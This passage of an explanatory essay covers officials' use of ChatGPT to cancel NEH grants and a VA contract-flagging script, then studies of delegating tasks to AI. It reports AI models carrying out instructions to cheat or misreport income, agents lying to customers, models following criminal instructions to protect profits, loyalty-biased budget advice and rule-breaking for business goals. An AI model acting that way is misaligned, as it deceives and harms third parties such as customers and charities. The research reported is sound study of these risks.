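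ChatGPT answered yes for a project to save old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, saying that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. It also answered yes for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans after the Civil War. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for one for veterans in West Texas.

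These answers are hard to fit to any one definition. McMahon quotes a dictionary definition of DEI as a set of values and practices for including people in a group or organisation. Fox defined it much more broadly when lawyers questioned him, saying the massacre documentary counted because it was "focused on a singular race".

| Project | DEI as an organisation's inclusion practices | DEI as any focus on a minority or on women | ChatGPT's answer |
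|---|---|---|---|
| Colfax Massacre documentary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese American veterans | No | Yes | Yes |
| West Texas veterans | No | No | No |
| Boston Pops recordings | No | No | Yes |

The broad reading explains the first three answers but not the one about the orchestra. Because Fox submitted each description without a shared definition, ChatGPT could apply a different meaning to each grant.

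The words "at all" did set a priority of sorts, because they made any connection enough, however weak. If a triage chatbot were asked whether there was any chance at all of an emergency, it would say yes for nearly everyone. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them. She may be right, but she cites no test with a neutral question that would show it. Fox's prompt didn't define DEI or say that a yes could lead to cancellation. Someone who asks whether a museum project relates to DEI might be writing a brochure, and then a quick, generous yes does no harm.

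### What the DEI label changed

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. According to McMahon, 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried a DEI label, or roughly 70 per cent of those listed, leaving some 400 without one. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by NEH staff, so 1,057 is not the number of grants for which ChatGPT answered yes.

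The grants not labelled as DEI help show how much harm the undefined term did. Cavanaugh agreed under questioning that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep, but unrelated grants weren't safe either. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the idea was to start with "a clean slate". The grants that survived were largely for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Even if ChatGPT had applied the narrowest definition of DEI, DOGE might well have cancelled the orchestra's grant because it dated from the Biden years.

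On 1 April McDonald tried to save some grants, writing to Fox that funding should continue where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote many of the rationales. He added that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. McDonald had formal authority over the grants, and the termination letters went out over his name, but DOGE had the real authority.

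The people who lost their grants knew even less. One version of the letter told them their grant no longer served "the agency's needs and priorities", without naming those priorities. When they sued, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. The method became known only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which found about 3,700 more documents.

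### Who answers for a criterion left to a model

McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH* and the Authors Guild's companion case. She found that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants, because Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair. She also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had picked out grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the previous administration, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to cancel.

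The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and neither Fox nor the government could identify a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also testified that he had done nothing to ensure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race.

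On this reasoning, leaving a term undefined gives an official no legal protection. Once he acts on the model's answers, he is responsible for the meaning of the term used to produce them, even if he never knew what it was. McMahon added that the accuracy of a DEI label made no difference, since the label marked a grant for termination either way.

Her reasoning is a limited guide to other cases. It applies constitutional rules that bind the government, so a company that lets a chatbot pick which suppliers to drop would face different law. It doesn't address whether OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bears any responsibility. The finding that DOGE lacked legal power also doesn't depend on AI, because the terminations would have failed on that ground even if Fox had read every application himself and applied a perfect definition.

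McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government must withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected, and it can't redirect the money on the basis of the terminations. She didn't order the government to pay the grants immediately, because claims for money due under a government contract may belong in a different court. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. On 5 August, McMahon ordered 2.5 per cent of the grant money held back for possible lawyers' fees.

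### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and buys much of what they need from private companies. An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined DOGE's effort at the department on 17 March. By the next day he had finished the first version of a script that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the script had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

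The script had the model first extract details such as the contract number and total value, then judge whether the contract was munchable. At each step, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words, which in a government contract contain little more than summary information. OpenAI's models could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department already had under contract.

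The main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. In a separate analysis, ProPublica found that the prompts didn't define "core medical/benefits", a "necessary consultant" or DEI. The model had to consider whether prices were reasonable, but the prompts contained nothing to compare them with. The prompts listed examples of direct patient care, but applying that list required further judgements, such as which medical equipment was "critical".

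The model read these undefined terms strictly. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a contract for checking medical records and billing, which it described as essential, because the work was a "soft service" and not care itself. A hospital can't treat many patients without records or an internet connection, so someone who read "directly" more broadly would have kept both contracts.

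Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to reposition patients. The first step had failed, and every field read "not found". The model flagged the contract anyway, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", because it assumed the work was administrative. But the contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices.

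Here the model had made up a rule to cut contracts when information was missing. A rule to keep them would have been easier to defend. If the department wrongly keeps a contract for another month, it loses a month's payments and can still cancel later, but if it wrongly cancels one for lift inspections, a patient may fall before anyone notices. Suppose a wrong cancellation is 10 times as bad as a wrong renewal. The department should then cancel only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure that it doesn't need the contract, by the same arithmetic as in triage, and a blank record gives it far less certainty than that.

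One section of the prompt, however, added clarifications in response to earlier mistakes, and ProPublica found that all these clarifications dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought the section probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the script wasn't "being aggressive enough". If people correct only this kind of error, each round of corrections makes the model more likely to flag contracts for cancellation, and nobody has to say how many needed contracts they are willing to lose.

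### Answer formats that hide the choice

Fox's format made it hard for ChatGPT to say that its answer depended on a definition. Each answer had to begin with a plain "Yes." or "No.", and Fox's spreadsheet then recorded the grant under one or the other. Without that rule, ChatGPT could have answered within the 120-character limit. For the massacre documentary, "Yes, if DEI covers any work on a minority; no, if it means hiring or training policy" takes fewer than 90 characters. The prompt also called for a factual answer, as if ChatGPT could look up which definition to use.

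Even a good caveat on each of about 1,000 grants would have been tiresome to read. The definition needed to be stated once, for the whole list. ChatGPT might have written at the top, "I've counted any project about a minority group as DEI. If you mean only diversity policies, most of these answers change to no." But Fox asked about each grant separately, so there was no place for such a note.

The Veterans Affairs model had more room for explanation, and its output stated that it was "assuming" the lift contract was administrative, and that records and billing were essential work. But the script sorted contracts only by label, so these statements had no effect on the result. A third label, such as "can't tell", would have set the lift contract aside for someone to read.

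The department had 30 days to review about 76,000 contracts, or more than 2,500 a day. Officials in that position need something to sort the list for them, so a model that left them a large pile of undecided contracts would defeat the purpose. But many contracts raise the same doubt, so a few questions can cover most of them. For example, the model flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work themselves. If an official took 6 minutes to answer one question about that whole group, that would be less than a second per contract.

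The program around the model has to make such a question possible. A model that is given one contract at a time has no way to detect that 500 others raise the same issue. Lavingia could have run the script on a hundred contracts, had the model list the terms it found unclear, and taken that list to the people who run the hospitals. The list might have included, "Hospitals depend on internet service, records and equipment maintenance, but none of these is care itself. Should I treat them as supporting patient care?"

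Part of the answer was already in the law that set up NEH, which directs the agency to support work on the country's diverse heritage, including the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. McMahon found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had read it. A model given that text could have pointed out that the question took something Congress had listed as a reason to fund grants and treated it as a reason to cancel them. The model would then have had grounds to return the choice to the agency's chair instead of leaving it with the man typing the prompt.

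### Reviewing a list that a model has sorted

The department told its critics that people made the decisions. Its press secretary told ProPublica that cancellations followed multiple reviews by VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia said that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. He handed over the list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below.

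An ordering like that probably affects the review, even if the reviewers are conscientious. They see the flagged contracts first, each with a reason for cancelling it, and someone has to argue for keeping each one, while contracts further down need no defence. Careful reviewers can keep a needed contract that the model flagged, but they are less likely to find a wasteful one that it missed.

Nobody has measured how strong this effect was at Veterans Affairs. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. It couldn't work out what share of the 2,000 flagged contracts was cancelled, because the department wouldn't release a full list. Staff described having only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters, which is about twice the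 space ChatGPT had at NEH but still too little to explain what a hospital needs. Both accounts predate Lavingia's script, so they show how rushed the department's reviews could be, not how reviewers treated his list.

The evidence from NEH is much stronger because it comes from sworn testimony. The acting chairman read the rationales, objected to some of them and was overruled. In practice, the men who made the decisions took no further step once they had a rationale from ChatGPT.

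### Errors a clearer prompt would not have fixed

Better definitions would have prevented only some of the errors at the two agencies.

| Example | Main cause | Would a defined priority have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract values of $34 million | Misread documents | No |
| Ceiling lifts | Missing text, and no rule for missing text | Partly |
| VA internet service | "Direct" patient care left undefined | Probably |
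| Boston Pops recordings | DEI left undefined | With the label, but perhaps not the outcome |
| Colfax Massacre documentary | The officials' own aim | No |

The wrong contract values were a data error that stating priorities would not have fixed. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already held the right figures, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the mistakes.

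At the other extreme, ChatGPT's answer about the massacre documentary matched Fox's own view. He agreed with it when lawyers showed it to him, and he had already searched the grants for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" before he first met NEH's leaders. If ChatGPT had asked him what DEI meant, he would probably have chosen the broad reading. The question would still have had some value, because he would have had to write down that a focus on one race was grounds for cancellation, and McDonald or a government lawyer could have objected before the letters went out. Given how DOGE treated McDonald's other objections, an objection might not have saved the grant.

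Lavingia most clearly failed to state his priorities for the about 500 contracts that the model flagged because VA staff could supposedly do the work. His prompt listed such tasks as easy to bring in-house. But he told ProPublica that he didn't want to cut contracts if the department would then have to hire people, which it couldn't do during a hiring freeze. The administration was also planning to cut around 80,000 of the department's jobs. Lavingia knew about the freeze and cared about its consequences, so he could have answered a question about it in a sentence.

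## Vague goals that let people avoid asking for dishonesty

Lavingia would probably have been glad to answer a question about the hiring freeze, but some people would rather not be asked. Someone who tells an AI to "get me the best result" may be deliberately vague, hoping that it will bend a rule without being told to.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Almost everyone was honest when they did the reporting themselves, but very few were when they only had to set a goal for a machine.

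### Ten die rolls, reported in person or by machine

In the main task, each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number. Participants earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. A participant who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first two experiments, some participants reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a simple program in one of three ways. With explicit rules, they wrote down which number the program should report for each face of the die. With training examples, they picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to imitate: all true, sometimes inflated, or all sixes. With a goal, they set a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a later experiment, 390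 people wrote instructions in their own words.

| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine, following explicit rules | about 75% |
| By a machine, trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine, given a goal on a dial | 12–16% |
| By an agent, following written instructions | about 75% |

The second experiment let people decide whether to delegate at all. About half did, and they cheated at nearly the same rates as people who had no choice. The 25 per cent figure for written instructions relies on what the writers said they had meant. Independent raters who read the same instructions saw a request to cheat in 40 per cent of them.

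The figure for the dial also needs careful interpretation, because only one of its seven notches counted as honest. Someone who turned it at random would look honest 14 per cent of the time, about the rate the researchers found. But more than a quarter of participants turned the dial all the way to profit, roughly twice as many as chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

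### Why "maximize profit" is easier to say

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at looking dishonest, to themselves or to others. Writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" causes about as much discomfort as telling the lie in person. Turning a dial towards profit earns the same money with less discomfort, because the machine works out the lie. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

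Vagueness doesn't fully explain the cheating. A quarter of participants cheated under explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't predicted, so handing the report to a machine seems to give people some cover even when the instruction is clear. Most people who used a text box asked for honest reports, even though they could have been as vague as they liked. Unlike the text box, the dial gave people a respectable phrase they could choose without having to write it themselves.

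Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, giving 788 people the same dial. They varied whether participants could preview exactly what the program would report at each setting, and whether the ends of the dial were relabelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

People with the preview tried between seven and eight settings on average, compared with about three without it, but they didn't cheat less. The new labels raised the share of fully honest settings from 11 to 30 per cent and cut the share of fully dishonest ones, now labelled as cheating, from 31 to 20 per cent. Having an acceptable name for the act apparently mattered more than not knowing what the machine would do. Participants may also have taken the word "cheating" as a sign that the researchers disapproved.

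In the die game, "maximize profit" has only one solution, ten sixes. The same phrase sounds harmless in a real business, where most of the many ways to make money are honest, but it may still lead an AI to a dishonest one. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, an AI that maximises risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy, even if such strategies are rare. The exception is when its objective allows enough for the risk of unethical strategies. The AI picks the strategy with the highest return, and where breaking rules raises returns, rule-breaking strategies are over-represented at the top. As the number of strategies grows, the chance of picking an unethical one approaches certainty, except where extreme returns are common.

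### Who carried out the dishonest instructions

The researchers gave the written instructions for the die game to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by reporting what the writer wanted. GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while the people carried out 42 per cent.

They then repeated the exercise with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. When the instruction was to declare nothing, GPT-4 obeyed 61 per cent of the time and human agents 26 per cent. Both groups declared the full income in 35 per cent of these cases, but people declared part of it much more often, 39 per cent of the time against GPT-4's 4 per cent.

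In January 2025 the researchers tested whether adding a warning would stop four models from cheating in the die game. Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The mildest warning summarised values that the models' developers profess, saying that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest forbade misreporting "under any circumstances". The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instruction.

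GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's instruction. That was also the best option in the tax game. Rahwan points out that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a line. A company could add it automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

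### Newer models

These compliance rates come from models from 2023 and 2024, so they may not hold for current ones. Newer models may also reason for longer before they answer, and longer reasoning made models more honest in the tests reported in *Think Before You Lie* (2026). The closest recent evidence comes from other tasks.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose company would save money by withholding something it owed a customer, such as a refund. A neutral question beforehand confirmed that the model knew what the customer was owed. In one version, the model received a business goal that favoured the company, similar to a setting that prioritises profit, but no instruction to lie. In the other, the model was told to deny the claim and invent a reason.

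| Model | Lied with only a business goal | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22–33% | 91–92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The ranges cover customers who began with low, medium or high trust in the agent. Thirteen of the 18 models lied at least 83 per cent of the time when told to, though the prompt for that version also contained worked examples of lies. So a vague commercial goal no longer produces lies in some models but still does in others. A user who wants lies without having to ask for them can choose a model that still produces them, perhaps without fully admitting why.

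A model's record on serious crimes is a poor guide to how it handles small lies. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 12 of 16 models instructed to protect a company's profits followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, yet it had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice. A company also can't rely on telling its model to follow the law. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 forum post, reports that AI agents in simulated businesses didn't reliably follow European data-protection and AI law when told to.

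### What the user has to own

Telling the ticket manager which weight the AI used gives her control over her list, but telling a user who was counting on silence means he can no longer say he didn't know. An AI that considered only the harm to him would never ask, because silent cheating gives him what he hoped for. The AI should speak up because the cheating harms someone else, such as the Red Cross or the customer with a claim to a refund.

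Delegating to a machine can help people avoid blame outside the laboratory. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people may judge a bad outcome more leniently when the person responsible delegated the task to a machine rather than to another human. The machine's output can also provide an excuse. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), an AI agent competing for a client admitted to deception but wrote that it was "strictly following the system instructions to win". The user can then blame the machine for the method, while the machine's explanation cites the user's goal. A court may accept neither excuse, as the officials found when they tried to blame ChatGPT for the grant cancellations.

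If the AI asks, "Should I report the true roll or the highest?", the user has to state a choice. Rahwan notes that it's impossible to tell from a log containing only "maximize my profit" whether the user had an innocent goal or was hinting at cheating. The user's answer would make the intent clear, which protects honest users as much as it exposes dishonest ones.

Nobody hired the AI as a moral supervisor, though, and users could fairly resent it for acting like one. Most people who ask for more profit mean nothing improper by it. If the AI refuses, it treats them as suspects and leaves the work undone. It may instead do the work and add a lecture, but then it is criticizing them for a request they never made. When it asks the neutral question, it only seeks information a human clerk would also need, without judging the answer.

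A neutral question would still influence people. The explicit-rules version of the die game came close to asking it six times, once for each face, and about 75 per cent of participants were honest, against 12 to 16 per cent with the dial. The two interfaces differ in too many ways for explicitness to explain the whole gap, and neither study tested the neutral question. But a dial marked "profit" also influences people, towards cheating, so omitting the question doesn't avoid influencing them. The failure of Engelmann's preview suggests that the user has to give an answer. People who only saw the false numbers went ahead, whereas people who had to write them were more reluctant.

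The question may put the idea of cheating into someone's head. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that people follow an AI's advice to cheat as readily as a human's. A question isn't advice, but it does present the highest number as something the user can have. The AI also shouldn't offer a false number if it would refuse to report one.

In the die game, a better response than any of these is for the AI to report the rolls honestly and say so: "I've reported the rolls as they came up, which earns you 35 cents." The rules already require reporting the number on the die, so the user has no open choice to settle, and the AI doesn't need to ask a question or lecture him. This also suits the participant who wouldn't be too sad to earn a bit more, since he never asked for a lie. If he wants one, he has to say so, and the AI can decline that one request.

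A neutral question is more useful when both answers are permissible. Someone who wants to pay less tax might want to claim only the deductions that clearly apply, or also to claim some arguable ones and disclose them. The AI can ask which they prefer without implying anything about their character.

In *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis goes further and suggests limits on vague, goal-only instructions in areas such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. A broad limit would burden many honest people who just want the work done. A limit on ready-made controls like the profit dial, where a designer chose the words, would be easier to justify. The experiments also support leaving people free to do a task themselves, as 74 per cent of participants said they would prefer to do in future.

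### From dice to taxes, sales and hiring

Behavior in the die game predicts some real conduct, including fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the way people instruct a machine can change how honest they are. They are much weaker evidence of how large the change would be elsewhere, because the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents, there was no penalty, and lying took money only from a research budget.

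Real taxes involve larger sums, audits and fines, which probably deter some of the people who cheated for pennies. People can also lower their taxes legally, so "minimize my tax burden" has an honest meaning that "maximize profit" lacks in the die game. The tax game includes the temptation to hide income, and a charity that participants supported bears the loss, but the game leaves out most of tax law.

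In sales, a customer may check the claim, complain or never come back, and it is harder to tell enthusiasm from a lie than to tell a 2 from a 6 on a die. The seller may also not know that the machine has lied. Köbis and colleagues mention a writing tool that US regulators sanctioned because it turned vague guidance into product reviews with specific, false details. A user of that tool might have wanted fake reviews, or might have expected a polite paragraph.

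A manager who asks an AI for candidates who will "fit in" may want to screen out older applicants without saying so, or may just want people who work well in a team. The die experiments make it plausible that some managers use such phrases as cover, but they can't show how many or which ones. Hiring has no equivalent of the true die roll, so the AI can't offer this manager a choice between a true ranking and a false one. It can ask which skills or habits count as fitting in, and a manager with a lawful answer should find that question easy.

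## Business strategy drafted without a stated aim

A company owner who asks an AI to "draft our strategy" is often vague because nobody has settled the aim, whereas a manager who asks for people who "fit in" may know exactly what he means. The owner also leaves more to the AI, without saying so, than someone who asks it to "triage these" tickets. The tickets already exist, but for a strategy the AI also has to come up with the options and decide how far ahead to look, how much risk to take and whose interests count.

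Suppose a company that makes bicycle locks can either keep selling its present range, which earns £400,000 a year, or develop an electronic lock, which would lose £300,000 a year for two years and then earn £700,000 a year. After six years, the present range would have earned more in total, £2.4 million compared with £2.2 million. After seven, the electronic lock would have earned more, £2.9 million compared with £2.8 million. An AI that recommends either plan on these figures has in effect chosen a time horizon.

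The figures also assume that the electronic lock works. If there is a one-in-four chance that it fails and bankrupts the company, an owner with other investments might accept the risk, while an owner with no other income might not. The employees would share the risk but not the profits. If the company has promised to repair its old locks for life, the AI also has to decide whether that promise limits the plan.

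### Seven models and seven business tensions

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, a Harvard Business Review article, report what models recommend when they have to pick a side. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Each model had to choose between two answers to a common business tension. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven tensions:

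- exploring new areas or exploiting existing strengths
- centralising or decentralising
- the short term or the long term
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation (selling something distinctive) or commoditisation (selling something standard at a low price)
- automation (replacing workers with technology) or augmentation (helping them with it)

The models nearly always chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They differed noticeably only on whether to explore or exploit, with ChatGPT tending to favour exploring and other models leaning towards exploiting. The researchers varied the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and reworded the prompt, for example by asking for pros and cons. Neither change had much effect on the models' preferences.

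Giving every company the same answer is a fault only if the right answer differs between companies. Helping workers may be better than replacing them at most firms, but having the lowest costs is a well-established way to win, and some companies should choose it. A company that will run out of cash in three months has to get through those months first, yet the models favored long-term strategies even where short-term measures could be critical for survival.

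Romasanta and colleagues trace the pattern to the text that models learn from, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) likewise argues that how well or badly a model performs depends on how often patterns occur in its training data. If they are right, the default priorities behind the lock company's strategy come largely from popular business writing.

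The forced choice gave the models no chance to ask what the company wanted, so it may make them look more rigid than they would be in ordinary use. But when they were free to avoid choosing, they often recommended both options at once. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this the "hybrid trap". An owner who is advised to sell both the cheapest and the most distinctive locks on the market still doesn't know where to spend the money.

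### A priority or a habit of response

In the triage research, Yamin and colleagues inferred a model's priorities from its decisions, which is possible only if the decisions follow some stable rule. A model with a real priority should keep the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the order of the options, but change its answer when a relevant detail, such as the deadline, changes enough. The models in the strategy study seem to fail the second requirement, because the company's circumstances barely affected their choices.

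In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested both parts on 30 models, giving each model 960 prompts. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave no deadline, so the model had to rely on its default. Claude Opus 4.7 and three small Qwen models mostly took the later payment, whichever option was presented first.

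Given a choice between a sooner and a later payment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose whichever was listed second about 90 per cent of the time. They took the later payment nearly 100 per cent of the time when it was listed second, but only about 20 per cent when it was listed first. The average of 60 per cent could be mistaken for a mild preference for the long term. An owner who typed two plans into such a model might get a recommendation that depended on which one he typed last.

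Other prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, so that only the six-month payment could arrive in time. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 then chose correctly every time, although Sonnet 4.6 had mostly followed the order of the options when there was no deadline. One of the small Qwen models steadily preferred the long term without a deadline, but with a two-year deadline it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the options. So a model with a steady default may still fail to apply a priority it is given.

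Even a steady preference for the later payment is weak evidence of patience in this test, because most businesses that could afford to wait would choose it. A business would have to earn about 18 per cent a year to turn $20,000 into $100,000 over the nine and a half years between the two payments, and about 40 per cent a year to reach $500,000.

A standard questionnaire about smaller sums is more informative. On it, the models discounted future money at between a third and an eighth of the rate that people do, which suggests they are very patient. But when one of them, Qwen3-4B, reasoned in writing first and the researchers kept raising the later reward, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, because the $31 would be available for "immediate needs". That model is hard to describe as patient or impatient. It seems to have learned phrases about money that it applies whether or not they fit.

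### Default attitudes to risk

Models behave more consistently when they choose between risks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. They showed each pair in both orders so that they could remove any effect of position. They then fitted each model's choices to a formula in which the value of a portfolio is

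return − *β* × (standard deviation² + return²).

A model with a higher *β* gives up more return to avoid risk. All 12 models were risk averse, but their *β* ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a safe portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 40.

| Model | *β* | Value of the safe portfolio | Value of the risky portfolio | Choice |
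|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 4.6 | 6.8 | Risky |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 3.6 | −7.2 | Safe |

Both models know the same facts about the portfolios, and they recommend opposite investments.

These defaults are closer to real priorities than the choices about time are. No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk, and the models rarely preferred portfolio A to B, B to C, and C to A. The order of the options could decide the outcome only when two portfolios were almost equally attractive, but people tend to ask for strategic advice when their options look that close.

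The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, and several, such as GPT-4o, are now old. A model that writes a ten-page strategy for a lock company may weigh risk differently. Still, an owner who never mentions risk has no reason to expect the model's default attitude to risk to match his own.

A company can also set the default itself by retraining the model. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small open model, Llama 3.1 (8B), towards a *β* of 0.0045, and the retrained model's choices on new portfolios implied 0.00456. Few firms would retrain a model to write one strategy document, but an investment firm that delegates thousands of decisions might find it worthwhile.

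### Whose interests count, and which rules still apply

The word "our" in "draft our strategy" could refer to the owners, the staff or the chief executive who typed it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model's advice depends on whom it reports to. Eight models recommended how much of a research or marketing budget a fictional company should cut. A document in the prompt disclosed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to miss that target by $30,000 in half the trials and to beat it by $40,000 in the other half.

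When the bonus was in danger, models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1 per cent of the budget on average, while those that reported to an outside auditor cut an extra 4.3 per cent. Some of the extra cutting may be reasonable, since missing an earnings target can matter to a company for other reasons. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference between the two groups to loyalty, but it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

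A follow-up experiment makes loyalty a more convincing explanation. When the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor, the extra cut was 12.2 points, compared with 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. However, three of the original eight models made no significant extra cut for the chief executive.

So and Imas also tried to prevent the effect. Telling the models to consider all stakeholders barely helped, but telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced the extra cut from 9.7 points to 1.9. Unlike the second instruction, the first left the models to decide how much each stakeholder counted.

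A strategy may also conflict with a company's existing rules. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 scenarios in which a rule conflicts with a stated business goal. In one, a large customer will renew only if the company builds a custom feature. The goal is long-term profit, but company policy forbids custom features out of fairness to other customers. The model can follow the rule, break it to pursue the goal, or escalate the decision to a superior.

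Without any added pressure, people followed the rule in 71.8 per cent of cases and broke it in 10.9 per cent. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss behaved much like them. Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 broke the rule in 68 to 76 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated 79.8 per cent of them. The seven people who judged each scenario often disagreed, so the human figures don't establish the right answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. But the models differed enough that an owner who states a goal should also state which promises the plan has to keep. Otherwise one model might drop the lifetime repairs, another might keep them, and a third might send every hard decision back to an owner who wanted help with it.

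In some scenarios, the person deciding would also earn a bonus by breaking the rule. People broke it nearly twice as often in these scenarios, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss almost never did. A bonus may influence models less when it is offered to them than when it is offered to their boss, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

### When many firms get the same advice

Two people who own similar companies may want different things from them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people and five models chose goals in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player could try to make any of six potions whose recipes were hidden. People spread their attempts widely, about as much as if they had divided them evenly among 5.3 of the six potions. The models'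 choices were less varied, and separate runs of the same model resembled each other more than people did.

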